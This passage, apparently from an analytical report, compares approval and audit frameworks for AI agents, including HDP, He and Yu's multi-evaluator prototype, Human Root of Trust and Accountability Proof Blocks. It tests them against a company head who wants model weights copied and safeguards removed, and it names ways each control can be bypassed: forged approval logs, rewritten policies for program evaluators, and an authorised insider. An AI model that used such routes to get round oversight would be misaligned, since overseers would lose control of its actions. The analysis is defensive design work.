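Version 0.1 also signs every entry with one key, which belongs to the token's issuer. The entries therefore show that the issuer recorded an agent's action, not that the agent performed it. Dalugoda assumes that no attacker has the issuer's key. In the example, the company is the issuer and the head's staff look after the key, so he could have them write a complete and valid history of approvals that never happened. HDP also leaves the blocking of forbidden actions to the software that receives the token.

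### When the approvers are programs

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that can block an agent's actions. The agent has no lasting permissions of its own. To shut down a server, for example, it submits a request, and the system builds a file that states the proposed action, the current situation, the relevant policies, the risk and the most that the agent may be allowed to do. Several evaluators examine the same file. If enough of them approve, the system issues a temporary credential that works only for that action on that server, typically for five minutes. The system checks the action again before carrying it out, and records everything from the request to the result, including any objections.

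He and Yu built a prototype of about 4,500 lines of code with seven evaluators. Two check policies, two check what else depends on the server, one assesses risk, one simulates the outcome, and one passes the question to a human. A low-risk action needs three approvals from at least two of these groups, and a high-risk action needs four approvals from at least three groups. Six of the seven evaluators are programs, so four programs can approve a high-risk action without consulting a human. The human evaluator and the two dependency checkers can veto changes to specially protected resources.

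Their emergency route is stricter than many. The number of approvals can change, but the file, the limited credential, the record and a later review are still required. The credential typically lasts two minutes.

He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 invented requests, 2,400 of them unsafe. They caution that even a perfect score on some of their measures would show that the program enforced its rules in these cases, not that the rules were right. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the evaluators, the program that issues credentials or the store of records. In the example, the company head's engineers run all three. The engineers could rewrite the policy on removing safeguards, and six programs would then approve his order because it complied with the new policy.

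### Tracing every agent to a person

The central principle of *The Human Root of Trust* (2026) is that "every agent must trace to a human," which is almost the opposite of limiting one person's authority. The framework is in the public domain, and its creators offer it as a starting point for others to develop, not as a finished standard.

The framework has three parts. First, a biometric check establishes that a real and unique person is authorising the agent, without necessarily revealing who they are. Next, a security chip in the person's device ties the approval to that device. Finally, a program checks each of the agent's actions against what the person allowed and issues a signed receipt. The framework is meant to prevent cases where nobody is responsible for an agent, where a stolen password is accepted in place of a person's approval, or where the person is known but there is no record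 of what the agent did.

These checks would help against a thief who phones the engineer on duty with a copy of the company head's voice, because the thief would also need the head's device and have to pass the biometric check. They would not stop the head himself, who is a real person with a trusted phone and can authorise an agent to copy the weights and remove the safeguards. The agent's actions would all stay within the limits he set, and the receipts would show that he authorised them.

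The receipts could still make the company head hesitate if he expects a court or a board to read them. But the framework treats the verified person as the source of authority, so it has no step at which someone else can refuse. A company could add one by requiring three verified people to approve dangerous orders. Verification would confirm that they were three different humans, so the company head couldn't register two assistants' devices and give their approvals himself.

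### Which controls have been combined

None of these designs includes all four controls.

| Design | Several people must agree | Append-only log | Reversal window | Immutable component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability Proof Blocks | Yes, in one version | Yes | No | No |
| HDP | One after another | Yes, inside each token | No | No |
| He and Yu's prototype | Mostly programs | Yes | No | No |
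| Human Root of Trust | No | Signed receipts | No | No |

The tests of Accountability Proof Blocks come closest to a trial of all four safeguards together. They cover signatures by several people and attempts to alter the log, but they include neither a waiting period for cancelling decisions nor a rule that even the registered people cannot change.

The tests also leave out the most important attacker here, the head of the company. Accountability Proof Blocks protect against misuse of a registered person's compromised key only if others must also sign. HDP relies on the issuer's key being safe, and He and Yu assume that the checking system is intact. A realistic trial would give a tester the company head's passwords, budget and power to dismiss people, then measure how long the tester takes to get a working copy of the model without safeguards.
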